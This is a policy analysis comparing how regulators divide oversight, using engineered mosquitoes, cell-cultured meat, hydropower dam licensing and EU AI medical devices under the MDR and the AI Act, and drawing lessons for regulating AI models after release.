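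The agencies therefore took almost six years to settle jurisdiction after the USDA's refusal, or about seven and a half years including the wait for that refusal. Another three and a half years passed between the guidance and the first release. The regulators were not responsible for all of that time. The EPA decided on the new strain less than eight months after announcing the request, and the company also needed state and local consent.

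### What the FDA and the EPA both reviewed

The two agencies asked many of the same questions. The table compares the FDA's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2016) with the later review that the EPA describes in *Emerging Mosquito Control Technologies*.

| Question | FDA in 2016, strain OX513A | EPA in 2020 and 2022, strain OX5034 |
|---|---|---|
| Could engineered females bite people? | At most 0.2% of released insects would be female, and they would die within days | Oxitec releases only males, and must stop and spray if a female turns up |
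| Could tetracycline in the environment keep the insects alive? | No source near the site seemed strong enough | No releases within 500 metres of sewage works, livestock farms and certain orchards |
| Would other species suffer? | Negligible risk to predators, and no effect on an endangered snail nearby | No discernible effect on birds, bats, fish or endangered species |
| Which outside experts took part? | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the EPA | The CDC |

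Some of this review was duplication, but the amount is hard to measure because Oxitec changed strains. The FDA had examined insects whose offspring nearly all die, so the gene would soon disappear. Male descendants of OX5034 survive, so the EPA had good reason to re-examine how long the gene would last and whether any females would live. It also required weekly sampling of the mosquito population. Even if Oxitec had kept the old strain, it would have needed a new permit, because the FDA's clearance did not count under pesticide law. EPA experts had already advised the FDA on the hazards in 2016, but the company still had to go through a second review.

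MosquitoMate, an American company, had an easier time with a similar product. It infects male mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium, and when they mate with wild females the eggs do not hatch. The framework assigns microbial pesticides to the EPA, so it was clear which agency was responsible. The EPA registered MosquitoMate's product for the Asian tiger mosquito in November 2017, a month after the FDA gave up responsibility for Oxitec's. It registered a version for *Aedes aegypti*, Oxitec's target, in April 2024. MosquitoMate's insects are not genetically engineered and drew less opposition, so jurisdiction is only part of the explanation. *Oxitec and MosquitoMate in the United States* (Schairer et al., 2021) reconstructs both companies' histories from press coverage and public records, and calls American governance of such technology "diverse, complex, and opaque".

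Sorting by claim also lets a company influence which agency regulates it. Oxitec's EPA permit is for testing whether its insects reduce mosquito numbers. When the EPA granted it, it said the tool "could help combat the spread of mosquito-borne diseases like the Zika virus", which is also why the public would want it. But a company that claims only to reduce mosquito numbers does not have to show that fewer people fall ill, and it moves to the FDA if it claims to reduce illness. Neither agency therefore has to examine whether releases prevent dengue. This gap may be tolerable, since the same is true of ordinary insecticides.

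The 2017 guidance covers only mosquitoes. *EPN Comments on EPA FDA Product Oversight* (2023), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, listed two remaining needs, a principled basis for dividing other animal drugs from pesticides and a formal forum for questions about jurisdiction. The EPA has since accepted at least one other engineered insect as a pesticide. According to the Federal Register (2026), it received an application in January 2026 from the USDA, which had turned Oxitec away in 2011, for a strain of screwworm fly, a parasite of livestock, that produces only males for sterile release.

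Broader reforms have been slow. The three agencies planned to release an updated framework in December 2024, but the 2017 version was still the latest when JD Supra's *NSCEB Paper Outlines Policy Options to Modernize Oversight of Biotechnology Products* appeared. According to the USDA, the agencies have also considered a website that would tell developers which agency regulates their product, starting with modified microbes. The USDA planned to propose in July 2026 ending its regulation of plants and microbes already under EPA rules, which would remove some duplicated review. It had not published the proposal when the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported on the plan that summer.

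### Cell-cultured meat and the hand-off at harvest

Producers of cell-cultured meat take cells from an animal or a stored cell bank, grow them in steel tanks of nutrients, then harvest them and shape them into food. Cultured meat is hard to assign to an agency for a different reason than the mosquito was. Nobody doubted that it was food, but American law divides food between two agencies. The USDA inspects meat and poultry, including the animals before and after slaughter. The FDA oversees most other food and has long experience of cell culture from its work on medicines. Cultured chicken ends up as poultry, which the USDA inspects, but it is made by cell culture, without slaughter.

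In 2018 the FDA and the USDA both claimed a role in regulating cell-cultured meat, and cattle producers pressed for USDA oversight. On 7 March 2019 the agencies signed a formal agreement that divides oversight by production stage, with the FDA handing over to the USDA at cell harvest.

The FDA regulates cell-cultured meat until the cells are harvested. Before a product goes on sale, the agency consults the producer about the source of the cells, the cell bank, the ingredients of the growth medium and the controls against contamination. It then oversees the growing cells in the plant. At harvest, it gives the USDA the information needed to decide whether the cells may be made into meat or poultry products. USDA inspectors then check processing, packaging and hygiene, as they do in ordinary meat plants, and the department must approve the label. A producer needs a USDA grant of inspection for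 any plant that harvests or processes cells from livestock or poultry.

Two Californian companies were the first to complete the process. The FDA told Upside Foods in November 2022 that it had no further questions about the company's chicken, and told GOOD Meat the same in March 2023. The USDA approved both companies' labels and granted inspection in June 2023. The USDA stage took about seven months for Upside and three for GOOD Meat, and neither company had to change regulators in the middle of a review. The agreement seems to have produced little duplicated review because each agency had its own questions, although both can inspect a plant that grows cells and packages meat.

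GAO examined the agreement in 2020, before any of these products reached the market. It found that the FDA and the USDA had only partly followed its recommended practices for agencies that work together. They had not defined the outcomes they wanted, set a way to track progress towards them, or put in writing which agency would oversee cultured seafood. GAO noted that the agencies were dividing oversight while they still lacked basic facts about how companies would make the products commercially.

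Similar processes for culturing cells can fall under one federal regulator or two, depending on the species, because the division follows older law. Congress gave the USDA inspection of catfish and left other fish with the FDA, so cultured salmon stays under the FDA throughout. When the FDA finished its consultation on salmon from the company Wildtype in May 2025, the company needed no inspection grant or label approval from the USDA.

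Some consumer groups object to the FDA's part of the arrangement. The agency ends a consultation by saying it has no further questions, which is not a formal finding that the food is safe, and critics would prefer a mandatory approval. The USDA's reliance on the FDA's information partly addresses that objection for chicken and beef, because a company can hardly reach inspection without the consultation. It does not address the objection for salmon, which the USDA does not inspect. The agreement also leaves the states free to act. Florida, whose officials had let Oxitec release its mosquitoes, banned the sale of cultured meat in May 2024.

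The FDA and the USDA set up the hand-off in far less time than the mosquito guidance took. They agreed within about a year of the public dispute, more than three years before the first product was ready, whereas Oxitec was already waiting to start a trial when its regulators began to argue. The meat agreement was probably also easier to reach, because each agency kept the part it knew best and neither had to give up the whole product. The two agencies' joint plan with the EPA to streamline biotechnology rules also covers cell-cultured meat, as Clayton reported in *FDA, EPA, USDA Carve Out Biotech Rules* (2024).

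### Sorting an AI model by claim or by stage

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model, and other firms use it to build a symptom checker, a loan-screening tool and a tutoring service. If regulators divided oversight by the claims made for each product, none would act during training, because the company would not yet have promised anything about medicine or credit. Each later product would go to the authority for its field. Medical experts would then handle medical questions, but each authority would have to investigate the same underlying model, perhaps without access to the developer's records. If people began asking the general model for diagnoses, its developer could avoid oversight by the medical regulator by never advertising that use. American rules on health software already sort products by intended use and face the same difficulty.

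Dividing oversight by stage would handle the shared part better. One regulator could examine the training data, the developer's security and the tests for dangerous abilities, then pass a file to the authorities for medicine, banking and education when the model went on sale. The EU's AI Act roughly divides oversight this way between the AI Office and national authorities.

However, cultured meat is a poor guide to how an AI model should pass from one regulator to the next. Each batch of cells is harvested once and never returns to the tank, whereas developers keep changing a model after release, and their customers may train it further on their own data. A rule for AI would have to define which changes send a model back to the first regulator, and the 2019 agreement has no such provision to copy. Cultured chicken also goes to a single agency, which knows in advance that it will be food.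 The regulator overseeing training would have to prepare a file for authorities in many fields without knowing all the uses, and some faults would appear only in use. For example, a model might answer general questions well but miss a heart attack described in slang.

The EPA's conditions for Oxitec suggest how a regulator could monitor an AI model after release. The company has to sample the mosquito population every week and stop all releases if it finds an engineered female, and the EPA can cancel the permit at any time. A regulator could set similar conditions for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, an order to stop would not affect copies that others have downloaded.

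## Dam licences, where a lead agency must consult the others

Unlike the engineered mosquito and the cultured chicken, a private hydropower dam in the United States has a single agency in charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, licenses most power dams that the federal government does not own. A licence lasts up to 50 years, as GAO explained in *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010), and the owner then needs a new one to keep operating.

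Other agencies are responsible for the migrating fish a dam blocks, the river flow it changes and the public land it often stands on. Since 1920 Congress has left licensing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and its predecessor. But the commission must consult the other agencies and, on some matters, do what they require. Researchers have analysed hundreds of licences issued under these rules, so this arrangement is better documented than most between regulators.

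### Four strengths of duty

The lightest duty is in section 10(a) of the Federal Power Act. When FERC decides whether a project suits the river as a whole, it must consider recommendations from affected tribes and from federal and state agencies responsible for matters such as flood control, irrigation and recreation. It can then reject a recommendation, such as a state parks department's request for a boat ramp, as long as it can give a reason.

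Section 10(j) gives more weight to federal and state fish and wildlife agencies. FERC must put their recommendations into the licence unless it finds that they conflict with the Federal Power Act or another law. It must first try to settle the disagreement, and if it still refuses, it must publish its findings and the basis for them. Freeman and Rossi point out that this puts the burden of evidence on FERC, and they compare the result to a negotiation among several parties. However, FERC itself judges whether a conflict exists, and because the Act also aims at power generation, it can treat a very expensive recommendation as a conflict.

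FERC has no such discretion over conditions set under sections 4(e) and 18. If a dam occupies a federal reservation, such as a national forest or an Indian reservation, section 4(e) lets the department in charge of that land set conditions to protect it. Section 18 lets the Interior and Commerce departments require fishways, such as ladders that help salmon past the dam. According to a Bureau of Land Management case summary, the Supreme Court held in *Escondido* (1984) that FERC must include the Interior Department's conditions in the licence, and that the federal appeals courts judge whether they are valid. These departments have no formal veto, but a fish ladder can cost so much that the owner gives up the dam. Since 2005 owners have been able to dispute the facts at a hearing and propose cheaper alternatives. The Large Public Power Council, a group of publicly owned utilities, supports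 a bill that would limit both kinds of condition to a project's demonstrated effects.

States have the strongest power. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a project that may discharge into a river needs the state's certificate that it will meet water-quality standards. FERC cannot issue the licence if the state refuses, and any conditions the state attaches become part of the licence. The state loses this power over the project if it does not act within a year.

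A state's authority over a dam can depend more on which statute it uses than on what it is trying to regulate. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that California could not use its water-rights permits to set minimum river flows that differed from FERC's. Four years later it let Washington State set minimum flows through a section 401 certificate. The National Hydropower Association, a trade body, has campaigned for a Senate bill, S. 4944, that would bar states from doing so. Grandy and Hiatt studied approvals for new hydropower plants between 1978 and 2014 and found that states use their powers very differently.

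### What changed after 1986

Section 10(j) dates from the Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986. According to Echeverria (1987), in *The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986*, Congress began considering a new law because of a dispute over who should get a dam's licence when the old one expired, not because of fish. The Act also required FERC to give energy conservation, fish and wildlife, recreation and environmental quality equal consideration with power.

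DeShazo and Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists*, used the 1986 Act to test a theory about how Congress controls agencies. In this theory, an agency with one main mission tends to neglect its secondary duties. Congress cannot watch every decision, but it can give another agency that cares about the neglected duty a right to lobby the first. In their account, the Act made it harder for FERC to ignore the fish and wildlife agencies, and those agencies got FERC to take more account of the harm dams do to fish.

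Economists have tested how the same change affected individual decisions. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) covered 933 recommendations that fish and wildlife agencies made on 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The 1986 Act substantially altered FERC's decisions on these recommendations. The arrival of the Clinton administration had only a mixed effect, though one might have expected it to favour fish. Kosnik's larger study, *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, modelled nearly 500 licences issued from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influence on FERC.

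This is good evidence that the wording of a consultation duty matters, but weaker evidence of how much. The Act applied to FERC's licences generally, so there was no comparable group of dams still under the old rules. Public attitudes to rivers were also changing over the same years, and some of the shift might have happened anyway. The studies measure FERC's decisions, so they don't show whether the extra conditions left more fish in the rivers.

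### How long a licence takes

An owner must tell FERC at least five years before its licence expires whether it wants another, and must apply at least two years before. Many cases run past the expiry date, and FERC then extends the old licence a year at a time.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to consultation. Marten Law's *Hydropower relicensing set to triple* attributes it to the number of statutes, the extent of public participation and the involvement of up to eleven federal agencies, as well as states and tribes. The firm counts 41 dams whose owners applied to surrender their licences over a decade, largely because of the time and cost of renewal. The National Hydropower Association says state water certification is often a leading cause of delay, though it also wants Congress to narrow that power.

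These causes of delay overlap. An agency that wants to know how many young salmon die in a turbine will ask for a field study, which may take a season or two. That time is recorded as study time, but the dam's owner may be doing the study only because the agency asked. Other work continues during the study, so adding up the agencies' review times would overstate the delay.

If a dam may harm an endangered species, FERC, like every other federal agency, must consult an expert body, either the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service. *Same law, diverging practice*, a comparison of 123 consultations by the two services, found that the formal ones averaged 371.5 days. A consultation of that length would take up about a fifth of the five years between the owner's notice and the licence's expiry if all other work stopped for it.

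### Formality or veto

Many developers see the consultation duty in section 7 of the Endangered Species Act as a veto held by biologists, while some conservationists see it as paperwork that ends in approval. If either view were generally true, consultation would be a poor way to divide oversight, because the lead agency would either ignore the other regulator or lose the decision to it.

Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. The service can find that a project would jeopardise a species or badly damage its critical habitat, but no such finding stopped or extensively altered a project in that period. The median consultation took far less time than the law allows, which is normally 135 days for a formal consultation, including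 the written opinion. The service found jeopardy only twice, according to HeraldNet's *This study just undermined a huge myth about the Endangered Species Act*.

Malcom and Li's durations differ from the average of 371.5 days because the two studies measured different things. Their median mostly reflects informal consultations, which are the majority and end with a short letter agreeing that the project is unlikely to do harm. The 371.5-day average covers only formal cases, so a few very long ones can pull it upwards, and it comes from a much smaller sample that includes the marine service.

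The low number of refusals weakens the veto complaint, at least if a veto means stopping projects. But it does not show that the duty is a light burden. An agency that expects trouble may move a road or drop a project before it asks, and the database would record an easy approval or nothing at all. *Analysis of data on endangered species consultations*, a published reply to Malcom and Li, objected that their data reveal nothing about economic impacts, which seems right. The duty can also stop a project, as in 1978, when the Supreme Court halted the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year.

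The result is awkward for conservationists too. Li, who worked for the advocacy group Defenders of Wildlife, asked in the group's statement on the study, *New analysis dispels myths about the Endangered Species Act* (2015), why the service had "virtually ceased" finding that projects threaten species. Such findings were more common in the late 1970s, although 99.9% of projects went ahead even then. Agencies may have learned to propose safer projects, or the service may have learned to avoid findings that bring it political trouble, and a count of outcomes cannot show which.

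A better test of the complaint that consultation is a formality is whether the second agency catches anything the first missed. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019) could check this in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* because the marine service's records include both the acting agency's estimate of a project's effects and the service's own conclusion. Across 24,893 consultations from 2000 to 2017, the two agreed 79% of the time. Where they disagreed, the acting agency had underestimated the effects in 71% of cases, which is about 15% of all consultations, or some 3,700 projects. They also found that the marine service rarely declared a species in jeopardy, so it made nearly all of these corrections without a refusal.

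The service may be wrong in some of those cases, since the study used the experts' conclusion as its standard. Still, the review is more than a formality, because it changes the assessment in one case out of five. It also differs from an ordinary veto, because it almost never ends in refusal. The dam studies support the same conclusion, since section 10(j) changed FERC's decisions but left FERC the authority to make them.

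A true veto also changes whom a project's opponents need to persuade. Biber, in *The More the Merrier*, distinguishes an agency that lobbies another from one that can block it, though he regards them as points on a continuum. Opponents need to win over only the agency with the veto, but if that agency can only advise, they have to persuade the lead agency as well.

### The 2023 rules on lead agencies

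A project that needs several federal permits creates more consultation duties, and each permitting agency may have to do its own environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Congress amended it in June 2023 to make agencies share that work.

Agencies that must approve the same project now have to choose a lead agency in writing. They weigh how deeply each is involved, who has the power to approve or reject the project, and who has the relevant expertise. Anyone substantially affected by a delay in choosing can ask them to decide and, if they have not done so within 45 days, can ask the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to choose. The lead sets the timetable, and the agencies evaluate the project in a single document "to the extent practicable". They have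 two years to finish a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter environmental assessment. The lead can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant. If it misses a deadline without extending it, the applicant can ask a court to set a new one, normally within 90 days.

These terms resemble the 2009 agreement on power lines, except that an applicant can enforce the deadlines in court. The amendments changed less for dams, because FERC already led the environmental review, and they did not change the other agencies' legal powers. FERC can require the fish agencies to follow its schedule for the shared document, but it cannot remove a fishway that the Interior Department prescribes or license a dam that the state refuses to certify.

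There is little evidence yet that the 2023 rules have made reviews faster. An agency that began an impact statement on the day the law took effect could use its full two years and finish in June 2025. By then the Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn its government-wide regulations on such reviews, and the Supreme Court had told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies. Any speed-up since then could be due more to those changes than to the choice of a lead agency.

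Congress has passed another permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. According to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026), unions and the clean energy industry backed it, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it. Defenders of Wildlife argued that the bill would weaken environmental protections without dealing with the real causes of delay. The law suggests that legislators still found permitting too slow, but it is weak evidence on whether the 2023 rules were at fault.

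### Consultation on an AI system that changes after approval

A dam's concrete changes little in 50 years, so one round of consultation can remain useful for a long time. If a medical regulator had to consult a privacy authority before approving a triage model, the authority's advice could be out of date after a few updates to the model.

The endangered-species rules address a similar problem. An agency must consult again if it changes a project in a way that creates effects nobody considered, if new information reveals greater harm, if the project kills more animals than the service allowed, or if the government lists a new species that the project may affect. Similar triggers for the triage model might include a new group of patients or an error rate above a ceiling agreed by the two regulators. The error-rate trigger would work only if somebody kept measuring errors after approval, as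 Oxitec must keep sampling mosquitoes.

Speed would be harder to arrange, because a formal consultation of 371 days could last longer than the model version under review stays in use. The Fish and Wildlife Service handled about 12,000 consultations a year because most of them were informal, and it can also issue one opinion for a class of similar projects. A privacy authority could likewise approve some kinds of update in advance, such as retraining on new records from the same hospital, and reserve full review for a change of purpose or a new source of data.

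For most updates, the adopt-or-explain duty in section 10(j) looks like the best fit. It changed FERC's decisions, and it would not let a second regulator hold up every software patch by staying silent. A veto makes more sense at first approval, when patients do not yet depend on the system. A duty to consult has precedent among regulators of digital companies, since the EU's highest court has required competition authorities to consult data-protection authorities when their cases overlap.

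The developer and the lead regulator should also not decide alone whether an update is large enough to reopen consultation. In the marine consultations, the acting agencies had their own staff and a legal duty to protect species, yet they understated the effects of about one project in seven. The consulted regulator would need to see a log of all updates, including those the developer considers minor, and have the power to call any of them in for review.

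## AI medical devices in the European Union, one assessment under two laws

In the European Union, the outside assessors that already examine medical devices under device law, called *notified bodies*, will also check AI devices against the AI Act. A single notified body will cover both laws in one *conformity assessment*, the check that a product meets EU requirements before sale. No company has had to go through this combined assessment yet, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to devices until 2 August 2028. A reform of device law could replace the combined assessment before then.

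### How a scan reader becomes a high-risk AI system

Suppose a company makes software that marks possible tumours on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 treats software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, and sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis starts in class IIa. It moves to a higher class if a wrong result could cause serious harm or death, as a missed tumour could. Makers certify most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must assess nearly all devices in higher classes.

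The AI Act builds on this classification by treating a regulated product or its safety component as high-risk only where product law requires an outside assessment. The mammogram software needs one, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says most AI devices do too. It expects only a narrow group of self-certified devices to fall outside the high-risk category. A maker who could justify class I under device law would therefore usually also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties.

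The 2026 amendment to the Act narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health. A tool that predicts when a scanner needs servicing might therefore no longer be high-risk, but the mammogram software still is, because it is itself the device.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I to the AI Act lists the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk in this way. The list has two sections, and the AI Act applies differently to each.

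Section A lists eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts and radio equipment. Two of the eleven are the MDR and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The maker of a Section A product must comply with both the product law and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and some other products, and since July 2026 the law on machinery. The high-risk duties do not bind the makers of these products directly, but the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules under each sector's law. In the amending regulation, the EU's legislators say they expect the sector laws to absorb the requirements "in due course".

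For the mammogram company, the choice of section would affect when its duties apply and what they contain. The duty to use representative training data will apply from a fixed day under Section A, but under Section B it would apply once the Commission had written it into device law. The Commission would have some room to change the duty, because it would only have to take the AI Act's requirement into account. Section B also leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use AI, such as a hospital's duty to assign trained staff to oversee the software, unless sector law adds them. In return, the company would have one set of rules and definitions to follow.

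### One assessor and one file

Under Article 43(3), the company follows the procedure in device law for Section A products, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure. The company applies to a notified body with a technical file on the software and a description of its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The notified body already examines both under the MDR, along with the clinical evidence that the software finds tumours. Under the AI Act it will also check how the company chose its training images, whether the software keeps logs, and whether a radiologist can understand and overrule the software's marks.

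The notified body gets extra powers for this work. It can inspect the training, validation and test data where necessary, and run further tests if the company's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, although EU trade secret law still protects the company. If the training data fall short of the Act's standard, the company must retrain the model before it applies again.

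In 2026 the legislators amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act so that the notified body must also check the quality management system against the Act and keep auditing it afterwards, which the original article had not required. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. The legislators made the change in a law meant to simplify the Act and called it a technical correction.

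The company can keep one set of documentation for both laws. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets it add its AI tests and reports to the documentation it already keeps under device law. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for the quality system. For example, the company's risk file may already list tumours missed in dense breast tissue. It could add an entry for scans from a type of machine that was absent from the training data, along with the tests that address that risk. The company then signs one declaration covering both laws and puts one CE mark, the symbol of compliance with EU product rules, on the software.

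By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining these records. It must also ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with both laws together.

### What the AI Act adds to device law

The combined file has to cover more than a device file does now. Some of the AI Act's duties largely repeat the MDR, while others have no real counterpart in it.

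| Subject | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process for finding and reducing harm to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Training data | Clinical evidence about the finished device, but no specific rules on training | Relevant and representative data, with checks for errors and bias |
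| Technical file | Design, tests and clinical evidence | How the maker trained the model and where the data came from |
| Logs | No general duty | Automatic records of events while the software is in use |
| Instructions | Purpose, performance, warnings and limits | Help in interpreting results and, where appropriate, accuracy for particular groups |
| Human oversight | Design for safe use by the intended users | Design that lets the user understand, ignore or stop the system |
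| Accuracy and security | Reliable performance and protection against unauthorised access | Defences against attacks on the model, such as tampering with training data |
| Quality system | A full system for design, production and correction | Procedures for managing data |
| After sale | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |
| The hospital | Few duties, with much left to national law | Use as instructed, trained overseers and logs kept for at least six months |

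The legislators hold that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, including bias and unpredictable behaviour. That seems right for the requirements on training data and logs, but less convincing for those on quality systems and technical files, most of which will be familiar to device makers.

Device law also requires the company to show with clinical evidence that the software works for its medical purpose, whereas the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but no evidence that patients benefit. The two checks can catch different faults. If the company trained its software almost entirely on images from one country and ran its clinical study there as well, the results could look good, and a notified body that looked only at the study might miss the problem. A review of the training data under the AI Act would reveal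 the narrow sample. A careful reviewer could also catch it under device law, which requires evidence that suits the intended patients, so the AI Act review is partly a safeguard against a weak device-law review.

To test for bias, the company may need data on patients' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly. The AI Act allows the company to use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and requires it to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The notified body and the data-protection authority might both read the same study, the first to judge whether the bias test was good enough and the second to judge whether the company was entitled to run it.

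After the software goes on sale, the national authority that polices medical devices will normally police it under the AI Act too, although a country can choose another authority. The AI Office does not supervise medical devices as AI systems, even those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the software misses a tumour and a patient suffers serious harm, the company reports it under device law and not under the AI Act, which requires device makers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

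Updates are harder to handle because each law has its own test for them. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the software's purpose. The test in device law is based mainly on whether a change could affect safety or performance. The manufacturer has to apply both tests to each update, and the results may differ. For software that continues to learn after sale, the AI Act does not treat changes as substantial if the manufacturer planned and documented them at the first assessment.

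### The dispute over moving devices to Section B

The Commission proposed two different arrangements within a month. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 19 November 2025, proposed postponing the high-risk duties for devices but leaving devices in Section A. On 16 December it proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR that would move both laws to Section B. According to *Simplification for AI Medical Devices* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026), AI devices would then go through the device assessment alone, and the Commission would have to set AI requirements under device law, taking the AI Act's high-risk chapter into account.

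The December proposal was part of a wider attempt to cut the cost of device regulation. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation of the existing rules had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks.

Parliament used the Digital Omnibus, which was further along than the device revision, and went beyond the Commission's proposal. On 26 March 2026 it voted to delete Section A and move every law in it to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese technology institute. The Council, which represents the national governments, wanted devices to stay under both laws.

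Negotiations on 28 April failed. The two sides reached a deal on the night of 6 May that adopted the Council's position on devices and moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by the device makers' trade association, attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

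MedTech Europe argues that the MDR and IVDR already contain rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In its view, adding the AI Act's duties complicates compliance and could delay new products for patients without raising the standard of protection. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes pathology software for detecting cancer. The company already has to show that its software is clinically valid and manage the software's safety throughout its life. The association says a separate conformity pathway for the AI part would repeat that work without adding a meaningful check.

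This example overstates the duplication. Under Article 43(3), the same notified body examines one file in one procedure, and the AI Act's rules on training data do add a check. The stronger complaint is that manufacturers must do extra preparation, work with two sets of definitions, standards and guidance, and apply two tests to every update. MedTech Europe's statement on the deal included no figure for the extra cost, so the size of the burden remains uncertain, but it probably falls most heavily on small firms. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those employ fewer than 50 people.

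Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argued for keeping devices in Section A shortly before Parliament's vote. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations, and argues that "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in device law would not close the gap.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the Commission would carry the requirements over in full and on time. If it did, the mammogram company would face similar checks with less paperwork, and patients would lose little apart from the protection of the hospital's duties. If the new rules were late or weaker, notified bodies would go on assessing AI devices without specific rules on training data. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network (2026) welcomed the idea of putting the AI requirements into device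 law but expected a "disorderly transition". For machinery, legislators reduced this risk by requiring the Commission to have equivalent rules in force by 2 August 2028.

### Article 2(13) and the duties the Commission may limit

The deal also gave device makers a smaller concession in Article 2(13) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for Section A products where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt the necessary *delegated acts*, which are binding rules made under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. The acts must specify which AI systems and duties they cover, how far they limit each duty and on what conditions. They may not reduce the overall level of protection.

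The Commission's power to limit AI Act requirements for medical devices covers those for the AI system itself, such as risk management and data quality, and most duties of its maker, importers and distributors. It does not cover the hospital's duties, monitoring after sale or incident reports. Of the covered duties, the quality system is probably the easiest to limit, followed by technical documentation and the health-related parts of risk management. The Commission would struggle to justify limits on the rules for training data or logs, because the MDR has nothing equivalent. Human oversight is a harder case, since the MDR requires a device to be designed for safe use but does not require that people can overrule it.

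The legislators gave mixed signals about how far the Commission should go. One recital, a passage that explains a law's purpose, describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. Read literally, this leaves the Commission almost nothing to limit. Another recital accepts that product law can sometimes protect people equally well or better, and mentions the need to reduce burdens and duplication. Industry will probably rely on the second recital, and patient groups on the first.

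The timetable reduces the value of the concession. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by three more. If the Commission adopted its act on the last permitted day, the act would take effect in about November 2027, or February 2028 with the extension. Makers would then have six to nine months before the high-risk duties begin, and a notified body can take longer than that to certify a device. A company aiming to launch soon after August 2028 would have to prepare the full AI file before it knew which parts it could leave out. Taylor Wessing therefore advises makers to plan for both laws unless the Commission adopts limits.

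### The supply of notified bodies

A combined assessment needs assessors who understand both medicine and machine learning. The amended AI Act uses a list of codes to define what each notified body may assess. The mammogram company needs a body with the codes for medical devices and for AI that processes images. If the company added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the body would also need the code for generative AI.

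Around fifty bodies held a designation under the MDR in 2025. Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets such a body use its device designation to assess compliance with the Act's requirements, if the authorities have already checked its independence and AI expertise. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028, 18 months after the amendment that introduced this deadline took effect.

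What happens after that date is unclear. According to a recital, the power to assess AI devices on the old designation lasts 18 months, so it would expire six months before the AI duties for devices begin and help only companies that sought an AI assessment early. Article 43(3), which carries more legal weight than the recital, sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body that applied in time could perhaps continue while it waited for a decision. Even so, a company choosing its notified body in 2027 might worry that the body could not finish the assessment.

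The amendment tries to speed up designation. A notified body designated under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Where device law provides for it, a body can also apply for designation under both laws with a single application. But a faster procedure does not increase the number of specialists, and certification was already slow before the AI Act added work. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe's complex Medical Devices* (2025) lists certification bottlenecks and products withheld from patients among the effects of the current rules.

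Notified bodies also face new rules on the quotations they give customers and the time they take. The rules will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Notified bodies have questioned whether they have the resources to comply. If they are also short of AI specialists, they may turn away small customers or examine the AI part of a file less thoroughly.

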